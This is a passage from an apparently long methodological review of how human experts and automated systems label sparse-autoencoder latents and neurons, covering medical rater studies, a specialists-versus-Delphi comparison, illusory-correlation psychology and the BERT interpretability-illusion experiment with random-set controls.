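But a doctor could have explained the opposite prediction, alkalosis (too little acid in the blood), about as well. Slow stomach emptying can cause vomiting, which removes acid. People with a collapsed lung often breathe fast, which lowers their carbon dioxide and makes the blood less acidic. The doctor's ability to explain "acidosis" is therefore weak evidence for the label.

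The forced activation does not depend on anyone's interpretation, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The team set each latent to a value of 50 and counted a code as flipped if its probability rose by at least 0.5. Random directions flipped 3,681 codes, the same number as the latents of the SAE that contains latent 264. The SAE's links to codes were more informative overall than those of random directions, though a link between one latent and one code could still be an accident. When the team used the links to explain why the model had paid attention to words like "and", the SAE's links included the right code 89% of the time, compared with 26% for random directions.

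To test the label, the doctor would have to use it to predict activations on new notes. If the latent responds to acidosis, it should activate on a note about acidosis from kidney failure that mentions neither the stomach nor the lungs, and it should not activate on a note about a small collapsed lung in an otherwise healthy patient. Someone using the lay rater's list of topics would predict the opposite in both cases.

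Medical knowledge did not yield an explanation for every latent. Wu and colleagues found no theme in the examples for latent 129, and their two medical raters agreed that another latent had none.

### Two medical experts and an intruder test

Those raters were a licensed physician and a medical scientist trainee, both collaborators on the project. They took a version of the intruder test with four of a unit's top tokens and one random token, each with some surrounding text, so guessing would again be right 20% of the time.

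| Units | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Latents from a SPINE SAE (trained with a different sparsity penalty) | 56% |
| Latents from a standard SAE | 49% |
| Single dimensions of the model's activations | 45% |
| Random directions | 44% |

Surprisingly, the experts scored 44% on random directions, more than twice what guessing would give. The tokens on which a random direction is most active evidently have something in common, so the SAE cannot account for all of the experts' success with latents. If each percentage comes from 100 independent answers, the 95% interval for the lead over random directions is about −2 to 26 points for the SPINE latents and −9 to 19 for the standard SAE's.

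The two experts answered at least some of the same questions. On one latent, only one of them found the random token, and both said their choices in such cases were essentially guesses. Wu and colleagues report the combined percentages without an agreement statistic. They also had no lay raters, so the survey can't show whether medical training helped. A language model trained on medical text scored 46% on the standard SAE and 39% on random directions.

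### Five clinicians and 30 passages

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, studied a model that search engines can use to match medical questions with documents. The model turns each text into a single vector, and their SAE represents that vector using 64 active latents out of 3,072. A language model wrote a label for each latent from the texts that activated it most.

Five clinicians then read the labels of 30 latents with 30 passages, half of which activated the latent in question. They rated how likely the latent was to activate, from 1 ("Definitely not") to 4 ("Definitely yes"). The average rating for each passage had a correlation of 0.81 with the true activations. The AUROC was 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen activating passage had a higher average than a randomly chosen non-activating one 92% of the time. Classification based on these averages was correct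 for 27 of the 30 passages, with three missed activations and no false alarms.

With so few passages, the 95% interval for the 90% accuracy runs from about 74% to 97%. Each latent also has only one passage, which is too few to judge whether its label is good.

The choice of latents matters more, because the researchers drew the 30 at random from the 60 with the highest automated scores, which were the top 2.5% of the 2,379 latents they had scored on this collection of texts. A language model doing the same task on all the scored latents reached an average correlation of 0.44 and an average AUROC of 0.74. Comparing these averages with the clinicians' results doesn't show that clinicians predict much better than the model, because the clinicians judged only latents on which the model had done best. The study shows that clinicians can use the best labels, but it did not test them on ordinary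 ones.

Averaging hides how accurate each clinician was. If five people are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority answer is right 90% of the time. Five people who are each right 90% of the time and always make the same mistakes would also reach 90%. The difference matters to anyone who plans to hire one clinician. The researchers measured agreement between three language models on the same task, where the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 for labels of this kind, but they report no such measure for the clinicians. They could calculate an ICC or Krippendorff's alpha from the ratings they already have.

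The three missed activations may have reflected minor themes that a clinician would reasonably overlook, because Bouchacourt and Brison counted a latent as active on a text if it was among the 20 strongest there. The language model also had difficulty with lower-ranked latents. On activating texts, its average predicted probability fell from 0.45 when the latent was among the five strongest to 0.21 when it ranked between 16th and 20th.

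The study had no non-expert raters, and the task might not need experts. Labels had to be written in plain language without abbreviations, such as "heart attack" instead of "MI". One label describes a latent that reacts to texts about bone tissue, bone regeneration and bone cells, and most adults could probably match it to a passage about bone grafts. Medical training could help raters understand the passages. A latent labelled "kidney stones" is strongly active on a passage about urolithiasis, the medical name for them, although the passage also mentions "stone episodes". Having five lay people rate the same 30 passages would have shown how much the training helped.

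The clinicians work with Doctolib, the company that employs both researchers. This is less of a concern than it would be for interpretability ratings, because the predictions have right answers. The clinicians also started from a finished label, so they did not have to find a pattern themselves.

### Pathologists who never see the latent

In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026), pathologists supplied the names for latents but did not rate any. Gleason grading sorts prostate cancer into patterns 3, 4 and 5 by the shape of its glands. For an existing public dataset, three pathologists had outlined nine kinds of structure on each of 1,015 small tissue samples. The team trained its SAE further on 812 of these samples so that a few latents together predicted the fraction of the three pathologists who had marked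 each spot. This gave names to 69 of the 2,048 latents, such as "cribriform" for glands with sieve-like holes.

The pathologists drew their outlines on the tissue without seeing any latent, so they could not have made up an explanation to fit one. Their disagreements remain in the data because the target is a fraction of votes.

The method has drawbacks, however. The extra training changed the SAE, so the names partly describe what the team taught it rather than what it had learned on its own. A name that fits a group of latents can also be wrong for individual latents in that group. Of the 24 cribriform latents, 20 were linked more strongly to cribriform glands than to any other structure, but only one of the five latents for comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside tumour glands) was linked most strongly to comedonecrosis. The team could not name latents for three of the nine structures because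 too few spots had been marked by at least two pathologists.

Zafeiriou and colleagues report quadratic-weighted kappas of 0.75 to 0.84 between pathologists. These measure agreement on the overall cancer grade of a biopsy, in a different dataset, not agreement on the names or meanings of the latents. The team leaves a study of pathologists using the named latents to future work.

The best evidence that the names are accurate comes from removing latents. Setting the 16 pattern 3 latents to zero eliminated 98% of the system's pattern 3 predictions. Doing the same with the pattern 4 and pattern 5 latents eliminated 49% and 90% of the predictions for those patterns. Zeroing random sets of unnamed latents, matched for size and activity, changed the number of predictions by between −15% and +31%.

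Other work on medical and biological models brings in expertise in several ways, few of which measure agreement about units:

- For *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), four pathologists independently sorted real and computer-generated tissue images into classes and could mark themselves as uncertain. The team planned for Fleiss' kappa, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, and treated agreement as a sign of consistent interpretation, not as validation of the model. The pathologists judged images and chose from fixed classes, so this is still not agreement on what a latent means.
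- Eight pathologists carried out the expert evaluations for *Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment* (2025), and all eight are among its authors. Their knowledge and their stake in the results cannot be separated.
- Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, gave a language model the radiology reports that accompanied each latent's top X-rays and had it write the description. The expertise comes from the reports, which mention many things besides whatever activates the latent.
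- *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) replaces raters with Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. In the larger of two protein models, 233 of 476 concepts had a latent with an F1 score above 0.5. F1 combines precision and recall, and a latent can pass with a precision of 0.4 if its recall is 0.7.

A database has an advantage over an expert's memory because it holds a known number of possible explanations and everyone can inspect the list, but it covers only patterns that someone has added. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) tests, without using labels, whether a model has a latent that tracks cell identity.

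### Interpretability specialists against Delphi

If anyone is good at labelling latents, interpretability specialists should be. On images, neural network experts did not differ significantly from lay people at predicting activations, but the task did not involve labelling. For language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) cited a finding that GPT-4's explanations came close to the average quality of human ones.

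In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared labels from specialists and two automated systems for latents from the language model Gemma 2 2B. The specialists used Neuronpedia, which let them read examples, try their own prompts, and steer the model. One automated system was Delphi, a program that shows a language model some activating examples and asks for a description. The other was an agent, a language model that could run experiments before choosing a label.

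The researchers scored the labels of 27 latents in three ways. For detection, a language model reads a label and decides which passages activate the latent. For fuzzing, it decides whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the latent. The embedding score compares numerical representations of the label and the passages, without asking a language model for a decision.

| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Best on |
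|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 latent |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 latents |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 latents |

The specialists' labels scored much lower than those from a program that only looks at examples. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the specialists' labels were actually better, because they mentioned exceptions, set clear limits and described effects on the output, but that the language model doing the scoring could not apply them. They also say that more than 98% of a latent's activations lie below the clean-looking top examples, and that a label that accounts for these weaker activations needs qualifications.

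In an earlier check of 50 latents, the researchers rejected 19 of Delphi's labels, including "short substrings" for a latent that responds to tokens ending in "u". But they had chosen the criteria themselves, and the specialists wrote their labels to meet the same criteria.

### What the "so far" example shows

The researchers' best example is a latent that Delphi labelled as the phrase "so far", a label with a detection score of 97.5%. The specialist's label, which covered "so" and "thus" in "so far" and "thus far" plus the "to" in "to date", scored 59%.

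Any passage containing "so far" fits both labels. The labels disagree only on passages that contain "thus far" or "to date" but not "so far". If a reader applied both labels correctly to the same passages, the score could fall from 97.5% to 59% only if at least 38.5% of the passages were of this kind and the latent did not activate on any of them. This is very unlikely unless somebody chose the passages that way. The language model almost certainly misapplied the longer label, perhaps by accepting most passages that contained "so", "thus" or "to", which are common words.

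The short label's high score also means that "thus far" or "to date" alone activated the latent in hardly any of the test passages. The specialist may have been right to include those phrases, but including them could hardly raise the score on this test.

Two other examples support the researchers less well. For latent 11, the specialist wrote that the latent anticipates a next word related to applications, and this label scored 55% against 85.5% for Delphi's. That score may be accurate, because the label describes an effect on the output and detection tests how well a label fits the input. For latent 7, the specialist's label about grammatical words in nonstandard uses scored 30.5%. A confused scorer should score near 50%, so a score this low means that the label, as the model read it, fit text that doesn't activate the latent better than text that does. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that the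 label was accurate in manual tests, but they don't describe those tests as blind.

The embedding scores support the researchers' explanation, since the specialists trail by only 1.6 points there. The specialists' labels seem to contain about as much relevant information as Delphi's, at least by that rough measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote Delphi's labels and did the scoring, which could favour labels in its own style. Wording did affect the scores. On one latent, the agent made 45 attempts at rephrasing its label to gain about 2%, without investigating the latent further.

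The specialists trailed Delphi by similar amounts on simple and diffuse latents, so difficult latents do not explain the gap. On the five latents for which a single token accounted for at least half of the activation, where explanations should have needed little qualification, the specialists averaged 70.0% over the three scores and Delphi averaged 89.5%. On the five most diffuse latents, the averages were 59.5% and 76.2%.

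Parkhamchuk and Payne also take the low human scores as weak evidence of a ceiling, meaning that many latents have no short description that would score well. But they argue elsewhere that the scorer misreads careful labels, and if it does, the specialists' scores are little evidence of how hard the latents are to describe. Other work suggests that better labels are possible. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports that an agent that tests competing hypotheses improves on one-shot labels for Gemma 2 models, and *Multi-shot AutoInterp* suggests that some latents only look uninterpretable because earlier studies asked for an explanation in one attempt.

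### How to settle it

The simplest test would be to replace the language model scorer with people who had written none of the labels. They would predict activations from the specialists' labels and from Delphi's without knowing which was which, much as the five clinicians did. If they scored well with the specialists' labels, the problem was the language model. Trying several stronger language models would be an easier version of the same test.

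The passages should also change to include weak activations, in proportion to how often they occur, and cases where the two labels disagree. For the "so far" latent, researchers could check the specialist's additions in an afternoon by running sentences containing "thus far" and "to date" through the network and seeing whether the latent activates.

Labels that describe a latent's effect on the output need to be tested against that effect. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced intervention scoring, which rates how well a label describes what happens when researchers change a latent's activation, and found that it can explain latents that other scores miss. The label about applications should score well on this test if it is right.

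Paulo and Belrose's intruder test would let researchers examine the question of a ceiling separately from the wording of labels. If people reliably find the intruder for a latent, that latent has a recognisable pattern, even when every written description of it scores badly.

The published summary of the comparison gives neither the number of specialists nor any measure of how far they agreed. Having at least two specialists label each latent would show whether the 58% describes specialists in general or the habits of a few people. If careful human readers also fail with the specialists' labels, those labels are too complicated to use, however well the specialists understood the latents.

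## Seeing patterns in arbitrary sets of text

A doctor may be able to explain why a latent responds to both stomach emptying and collapsed lungs, even if the link is an accident. People without medical training do something similar with ordinary text. Pattern-seeking bias is the tendency to find a coherent theme in examples that nobody selected for one. Researchers can measure it with a random-set control, showing raters randomly drawn examples as if they were a unit's top-activating examples. The share of random sets in which raters find a theme is a baseline for the share of real sets in which they find one.

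### How it differs from carelessness and confirmation bias

Attention checks catch raters who don't read the examples properly, but they don't catch pattern-seeking raters, who may read every word. Closer reading gives them more chances to notice a coincidence. Hiring more raters doesn't remove a false theme that several of them share.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for something one already believes, and pattern-seeking can provide that belief. For example, a rater might read two sentences about elections and decide, through pattern-seeking, that the theme is politics. Confirmation bias might then lead the rater to stretch that theme to cover a sentence about hospital funding.

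Mixing real and random sets would help distinguish these errors. Raters who answer without reading would accept both kinds equally often, while pattern-seeking raters would accept many random sets but real sets even more often. Researchers could test for confirmation bias by showing the same ten sentences in a different order, since raters who cling to their first idea would then write different labels.

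*Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) explains false patterns partly by people's habit of noticing the cases that fit an idea. To judge whether a latent responds to politics, a rater needs to know how many political and non-political sentences activate it, and how many of each don't. People rely mostly on the number of political sentences that activate it. A page of top examples makes this worse because it shows only sentences that activate the latent.

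### False signs in patients' drawings

The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman ran the classic experiments on the Draw-a-Person test, in which patients draw people and a clinician infers personality traits from the drawings. According to Watts and colleagues, the Chapmans asked clinical psychologists in 1967 which features of a drawing went with which symptoms. 91% of them linked unusual eyes with suspiciousness, and 82% linked a large or emphasised head with intelligence. Earlier research had found that such links did not hold.

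The Chapmans then showed students a series of drawings, each with two statements about the person who had drawn it, for example that he was suspicious of others or worried about his manliness. The Chapmans had matched the statements to the drawings at random, so no feature went with any symptom. The students still reported links, the same ones the clinicians believed in. The Chapmans called this illusory correlation.

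In 1969, the Chapmans repeated the experiment with the Rorschach inkblot test. Most clinicians thought that certain answers, such as seeing feminine clothing in a blot, were signs of homosexuality, which psychiatrists then classed as a disorder. The Chapmans again arranged the materials so that these answers were unrelated to homosexuality, and students again reported the same link as the clinicians.

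The clinicians' 91% is an example of high agreement on something false. Clinicians and students probably shared the everyday association between suspicion and watchful eyes. Two raters who share an association can likewise both write "war" for a random set of texts that mentions a soldier, a treaty and a date.

Such associations also distort people's sense of how often things occur. OpenJDM's *Illusory correlations*, an online introduction to the subject, describes a 1967 experiment in which students saw every pair of words equally often but thought that related pairs, such as "lion" and "tiger", had appeared more often than unrelated ones. A rater who has "war" in mind may similarly overestimate how many of the ten sentences fit.

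Training did not stop people from seeing false links in a 1976 study by Dowling and Graham, which Watts and colleagues also describe. The study used the MMPI, a personality questionnaire with ten clinical scales. Students studied scale names paired with statements about behaviour, and no statement appeared with one scale more often than with another. Undergraduates reported false links for six of the ten statements, and graduate students who had completed a course on the MMPI reported them for nine. Ten statements are too few to show that the course did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

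Later researchers found the same effect with other materials. For example, King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, showed people handwriting samples randomly paired with invented personality profiles.

Participants in these experiments judged whether two kinds of thing went together, such as eyes and suspicion, whereas a rater interpreting a feature looks for one theme in a single set of texts. The results are a reason to expect raters to find the same false themes, but they don't measure how often this happens.

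### Objects in visual noise

People looking for objects in noisy pictures are a closer comparison. In *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, Whitson and Galinsky (2008) showed participants 24 grainy pictures. Twelve contained a hard-to-see object, and the researchers had used software to remove the object from the other twelve. On average, participants reported an object in 11.4 of the 12 pictures that had one. The baseline group also reported objects in 3.47 of the 12 empty pictures, or 29%.

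The researchers worried that traces of the objects might have survived the editing, so in a later experiment they used ten pictures of randomly scattered dots. The comparison group saw images in only 0.92 of the ten on average, or 9%. False themes are therefore more common with some materials than others, and a rate from one study may not apply to another.

Whitson and Galinsky mainly studied whether people see more false patterns when they feel they lack control. Participants who received random feedback on an earlier task saw objects in 5.16 of the 12 empty pictures on average, compared with 3.47 in the baseline group (p = 0.09). The difference was larger with the random dots (2.92 against 0.92 of the ten, p = 0.04).

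The finding that people see more illusory patterns when they feel less in control has not held up well. Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, ran seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the detection of agents, and found no effect in any. They also reanalysed an earlier meta-analysis and found strong evidence of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* notes that most of the failed replications changed either the manipulation or the outcome, so few tested exactly what the original studies had.

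There is therefore little basis for blaming false themes on raters who feel frustrated or powerless. The failed replications do not contradict the more relevant finding that people in the baseline groups saw objects in empty pictures.

### Instructions and individual differences

Asking people to look for patterns may make them see more. Van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017), in *Connecting the dots*, had people guess the next result after each of several random sequences of ten coin tosses. They told one group to look for a pattern. Afterwards, this group rated the sequences as more patterned than the other group did (4.03 against 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 7, p = 0.005).

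However, the researchers had told the other group that the sequences were random and that each toss had a 50% chance of being heads. The gap could come from the instruction to search, the explanation of randomness, or both. Asking raters what ten passages have in common resembles the instruction to search, because it implies there is something to find.

People also differed a lot in how much they saw patterns. In another of these experiments, 264 people rated ten random sequences, and the full run of 100 tosses, on a scale from 1 (completely random) to 7 (completely determined). The mean rating was 2.82, with a standard deviation of 1.51. People who saw a pattern in one sequence tended to see one in the others. Cronbach's alpha for the 11 ratings, a measure of internal consistency unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.95.

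The first sequence in the materials, HTHHHHHHTH, happened to read the same in both directions. About one in 32 random sequences of ten coin tosses does this, so a set of ten sequences has a 27% chance of including at least one.

Seeing false patterns also seems separate from recognising real ones. Van Prooijen and colleagues showed some participants chaotic paintings by Jackson Pollock and others the regular designs of Victor Vasarely. People who saw more patterns in the Pollocks tended to believe more strongly in well-known conspiracy theories (r = 0.36), but seeing patterns in the Vasarelys was unrelated to these beliefs (r = 0.00). Hartmann and Müller (2023), in *Illusory perception of visual patterns in pure noise*, found a similar link between reporting objects in images of pure noise and believing conspiracy theories about COVID-19.

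These correlations are too modest to justify screening raters for belief in conspiracy theories. But a qualifying test that uses only clear latents would probably fail to catch raters who invent themes, because such raters can also be good at spotting real ones.

### How many themes chance supplies

People find themes in random text partly because random text contains them. Suppose a rater can think of 200 properties that a sentence might have, such as being about war, containing a date or asking a question. Suppose also that each property is true of 10% of sentences and that the properties are independent. The probability that at least k of ten random sentences share a particular property is

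P(at least k) = sum over j from k to 10 of C(10, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ʲ

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j sentences from ten. For k = 3 this is 7.0%. The rater should therefore expect about 200 × 0.070 = 14 properties that at least three of the ten sentences share.

| Sentences that share the property | Expected number of properties, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| At least 3 of 10 | 14 |
| At least 4 of 10 | 2.6 |
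| At least 5 of 10 | 0.33 |
| At least 6 of 10 | 0.03 |
| At least 8 of 10 | 0.00007 |

A rater who accepts a theme that covers four sentences could find one in 92% of random sets, while a rater who requires the theme to cover eight would find one in only about one set in 13,000.

The number of examples matters as well as the share that fit. With only five examples, chance alone would produce a property shared by at least four of them in about one set in 11 (the expected number of such properties is 0.09). Chiaburu and colleagues gave their participants five images per latent.

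In real text, properties aren't independent, and this changes the picture in several ways:

- Properties overlap. A sentence about war is also more likely to mention a date, a country and a government. The average is still 14 shared properties per set, but they come in bunches. Some sets have very few, and others have a cluster that looks like one rich theme, such as military history.
- Some properties are more common than others. If half of the 200 were true of 20% of sentences and the other half of almost none, the average rate would still be 10%, but the expected number that three or more sentences share would rise from 14 to 32. Very common properties, such as being in the past tense, can cover eight of ten sentences by luck, so a rater has to discount them.
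- A corpus has its own topics. Suppose a property is true of 40% of the sentences in one collection. At least three of ten random sentences will then share it 83% of the time, and at least eight will share it 1.2% of the time.
- Raters invent properties after reading. If "war" fits only four sentences, they can widen it to "conflict" and then to "things going wrong", and each change makes a match more likely. No fixed list of 200 allows for this.

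The calculation does not predict how often people will report a theme. They may not think of all 200 properties, and they may dismiss a theme that covers only three sentences.

### The BERT experiment

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) measured how often people report a pattern in arbitrary sets of text. The team ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences came from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each sentence, the team recorded the activations of the 768 neurons in the final layer at a special token that BERT uses to represent the whole input.

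The annotators saw ten sentences at a time, all from one collection. Some sets were the ten sentences that most activated one of 25 randomly chosen neurons, others were the ten that most activated one of 33 random directions, and 29 sets were sentences drawn at random. The researchers annotated the sets themselves, with two annotators for each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the set was top-activating or random.

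They looked for any property that the sentences shared, including structural ones such as length. A pattern had to cover at least three sentences, and they marked which ones. Here are the results, with two rows calculated from the published counts:

| | Neurons | Random directions | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets | 25 | 33 | 29 |
| Both annotators found a pattern | 20 (80%) | 27 (82%) | 4 (14%) |
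| Neither did | 3 (12%) | 0 | 14 (48%) |
| Only one did | 2 (8%) | 6 (18%) | 11 (38%) |
| Single judgments that found a pattern (calculated) | 84% | 91% | 33% |
| Fleiss' kappa (calculated) | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Average number of sentences in a pattern | 6.80 | 6.89 | 5.05 |

Counting each annotator separately, 19 of the 58 judgments of random sentences (33%) were positive. Both annotators found a pattern in four sets, and only one did in another 11. The 33% rate is the appropriate baseline for a study with one rater per latent, such as the gated SAE study. The 14% that Bolukbasi and colleagues report applies when two raters must both find a pattern.

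An independent annotator finds a theme in a third of random sets, but two annotators agreed only slightly more than chance on which sets had one. They gave the same answer for 62% of the random sets, compared with the 56% expected by chance from their rates of saying yes, which gives a kappa of 0.14. Many of the themes in random sentences were apparently visible to one reader but not to another.

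The kappa of −0.10 for random directions needs a different interpretation because the annotators accepted so many of these sets. They agreed on 82% of them, but chance would give 83%. There was no direction for which both found nothing. As with the latents that nearly every rater accepts, there were too few rejections to measure whether the annotators could agree on which sets to reject.

The three kappas are also imprecise. By the approximate formula, the margins of error for the neurons and the random sentences are about ±0.4, and the neurons' kappa of 0.70 depends heavily on the three neurons that both annotators rejected. The data are consistent with people agreeing more about real patterns than accidental ones, but don't establish it.

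### Six annotators, very different rates

Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted the patterns each of the six annotators found, which ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 per set. The annotator with the highest rate recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, and another recorded 30 in 52. Annotators could name more than one pattern per set, so a rate above 1 does not mean that the person found a pattern in every set.

Some of this spread may be due to chance, because an annotator who happened to receive mostly random sentences would find fewer patterns. The annotators' totals also add up to 204 sets, rather than the 174 expected from two annotators for each of 87 sets, and the published account does not explain the difference. Still, the rate of 1.6 is far above the other five, which are all 0.92 or lower. The team concluded that some patterns may come more from an annotator's "(overactive) imagination" than from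 the sentences.

A lab that hired only the annotator with the highest rate to rate its latents would probably have reported a much more interpretable dictionary than a lab that hired one of the annotators at 0.56 or 0.58. Giving both labs' annotators the same random sets would show how much of the gap comes from the annotators.

### The same neuron, different themes

The study's best-known finding is that the theme of a neuron's top sentences changed with the text collection. The top Quora sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with a date and described historical events, and those from novels were about people taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Across the four collections, the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

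Each of these themes is easy to see when the sentences are side by side, so they cannot all be imaginary. Random directions produced equally strong themes, because sentences close together in BERT's activation space tend to be similar.

### Do human ratings show anything?

A sceptic could use these results to argue that human ratings are worthless as evidence about units. The argument goes like this:

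1. Raters find patterns in random sentences, although there is no unit to interpret.
2. Raters find patterns in the top sentences of random directions as often as in those of neurons.
3. There is no reason to think that a random direction stands for anything in the network.
4. If a test gives the same result whether or not a unit stands for something, a positive result is no evidence that it does.
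5. So when a rater calls a unit interpretable, this is no evidence that it stands for anything.

Finding patterns in random sentences is weak evidence that annotators' ratings are worthless. Individual annotators found a pattern in 33% of random sets but in 84% of sets of neurons' top sentences. The 95% interval for this 51-point difference is roughly 33 to 70 points if the annotators are treated as interchangeable. An annotator was 2.6 times as likely to report a pattern in a neuron's set as in a random one, and the chance that both annotators reported a pattern was 5.8 times as high for a neuron's set.

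The baseline can also be subtracted. Suppose some neurons have top sentences with nothing special in common, and that raters find a theme in 33% of those by accident. If raters never miss a real theme, the share of neurons whose top sentences have one is

(0.84 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.76

Correcting for the patterns raters see in arbitrary sets of text lowers a raw figure of 84% interpretable to 76%, and the true share is higher if raters sometimes miss real themes. The correction is useful, but most features still count as interpretable.

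Themes also covered more of the ten sentences when these were a neuron's top sentences (6.8 on average) than when they were random (5.05). If each positive judgment contributed one pattern, the 95% interval for this difference of 1.75 is about 0.6 to 2.9. But the size of a single theme is a poor guide to whether it came from a neuron or from random sentences. The standard deviation for random sentences was 1.96, so a theme one standard deviation above their average covers about seven sentences, more than the average for neurons.

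The themes in random sentences were also larger than chance would predict. With 200 independent properties, each present in 10% of sentences, the largest theme in a random set would cover about 4.2 sentences on average. The themes were probably larger because the collections have topics of their own, and Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest this explanation for the random sets in which both annotators found a pattern. Wikipedia contains many sentences about places, wars and populations, so a rater who notices one of these topics in ten random sentences has found something real about Wikipedia.

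The results by collection fit this explanation. Annotators found a pattern in 0 of 10 judgments of random Quora questions, 15 of 36 judgments of random Wikipedia sentences (42%), and 4 of 12 judgments of random sentences from novels (33%). However, there were only five random sets from Quora, and anyone who scans a table of results for a contrast is likely to find one. The gap between top sentences and random sentences was also smallest for novels, where annotators found patterns in 62% of judgments of top sentences, counting neurons and random directions together.

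These replies do not address the comparison between neurons and random directions. Raters found themes in 91% of judgments for random directions and 84% for neurons, so their ratings gave no reason to prefer neurons. The ratings do support the claim that a unit's top sentences have more in common than sentences drawn at random. Whether this similarity is evidence about the unit depends on whether the sceptic is right that a random direction represents nothing, and on what else could have made its top sentences alike.

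### Random sets for sparse autoencoder latents

The BERT study predates the use of SAEs on language models, and its 33% baseline may not apply to SAE features. SAE pages mark individual tokens, so raters can look for patterns in single words as well as in the topic. This gives them more chances to find a pattern by coincidence, but a good rater can also use the marks to rule out themes. SAE researchers often draw passages from a broad mixture of web text, where random passages should share fewer topics than sentences from Wikipedia do.

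The BERT annotators had designed the experiment, so they also knew that some sets were random. This probably made them more cautious than raters who assume every page shows a real latent.

None of the human studies of SAE latents described so far reports giving raters random sets of passages, although such a study may exist. They used other comparisons:

- The raters for *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* compared latents from two kinds of SAE. If they found false themes in a third of latents with no real meaning, this would raise the scores of both kinds.
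- Marks and colleagues had raters score randomly chosen neurons. These have their own top examples, so their scores are not a baseline for random text.
- Wu and colleagues included random directions in their intruder test, which is a random-direction control and not a random-set control.
- Tian and colleagues showed annotators unrelated texts one at a time, next to real examples, so the annotators were never asked to find a theme in an arbitrary set.

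Researchers have used comparable controls more often with automated scores. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* shuffled labels among latents and tested an SAE with random directions, as baselines for how well labels describe a latent's effects on the output. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used language models with random weights as a control and reports apparently meaningful scores for SAEs trained on them.

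Replacing human raters with a language model does not remove the bias either. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used GPT-4o to look for patterns in what 272 attention heads do. An attention head is a part of a language model that passes information between tokens. Five graduate students checked GPT-4o's answers. It was right about whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases, and in 87% of its failures it described a pattern that the students could not see. It also described a pattern for 95% of the heads that had one. These figures imply that it reported a pattern for roughly a third of the heads that had none. Newer models may do better.

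Some tasks are less vulnerable to invented themes. When raters have to predict activations on new text, as the annotators for *C²R* did, a coincidental theme doesn't help them. In the intruder test, if all five passages were random and one was arbitrarily designated the intruder, no rater could exceed 20% accuracy in the long run. Studies that only ask raters whether a latent is interpretable, or only ask them to write a label, don't have this check against invented themes.

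Adding a random-set control to such a study would take little extra work. The researchers could build each random set by taking one top passage from each of ten different latents, keeping the original highlighting. The page would look like any other, but no single latent would connect the passages. Raters should see these sets mixed in with the real ones, without knowing which are which.

If the judgments were independent, about 85 judgments of random sets would be enough to estimate a false-theme rate of 33% to within 10 percentage points. Each rater should judge enough random sets to estimate their own rate, since the BERT annotators differed so much. The random sets should also come from the same text collection as the real examples, because a baseline from Quora questions would have made the Wikipedia results look better than they were.

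## Real patterns that say nothing about the unit

Raters can also read the examples correctly and still be wrong about the unit. Suppose the top passages for a direction are all about football, and every rater writes "football". The theme is real, but it may come from the way the network arranges its activations or from the collection of texts, as with the bird photographs that made "bird" a correct description of any latent's top images. A random-set control misses this error because raters would find no football in randomly drawn passages.

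Two other controls can detect it. A random-direction control shows raters the top-activating examples of a direction chosen at random in activation space. A random-network control repeats the whole analysis on an untrained network with random weights.

### Why a random direction has a theme

Networks tend to give similar texts similar activations, so passages about one subject form a cluster in activation space. A random direction points towards some clusters more than others, and the passages with the highest values on it come mostly from the cluster furthest in that direction.

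In a hypothetical collection of 100,000 passages, each of 50 topics has 2,000 passages. If the values along a random direction are normally distributed within each topic with a standard deviation of 1, and the topic averages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the highest of the 50 averages will typically be about 4.5 and the next about 3.7. About nine of the ten passages with the highest values will then come from the topic with the highest average. If all the topics had the same average, the top ten would cover about nine different topics.

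Nobody chose this direction for its link to football. If the collection had contained no sport, the top passages would have shared another topic, and raters would have agreed on it just as well. A neuron is also a direction, so its top passages could share a topic even if the network never used the neuron to represent that topic.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this explanation on BERT, where annotators found themes for random directions about as often as for neurons. If a unit's top sentences are alike only because they are neighbours in the full activation space, they should be about as close to one another as each is to its ten nearest neighbours. The team scored the overlap between these two sets of distances from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions). The average was 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they hadn't (p = 0.0004).

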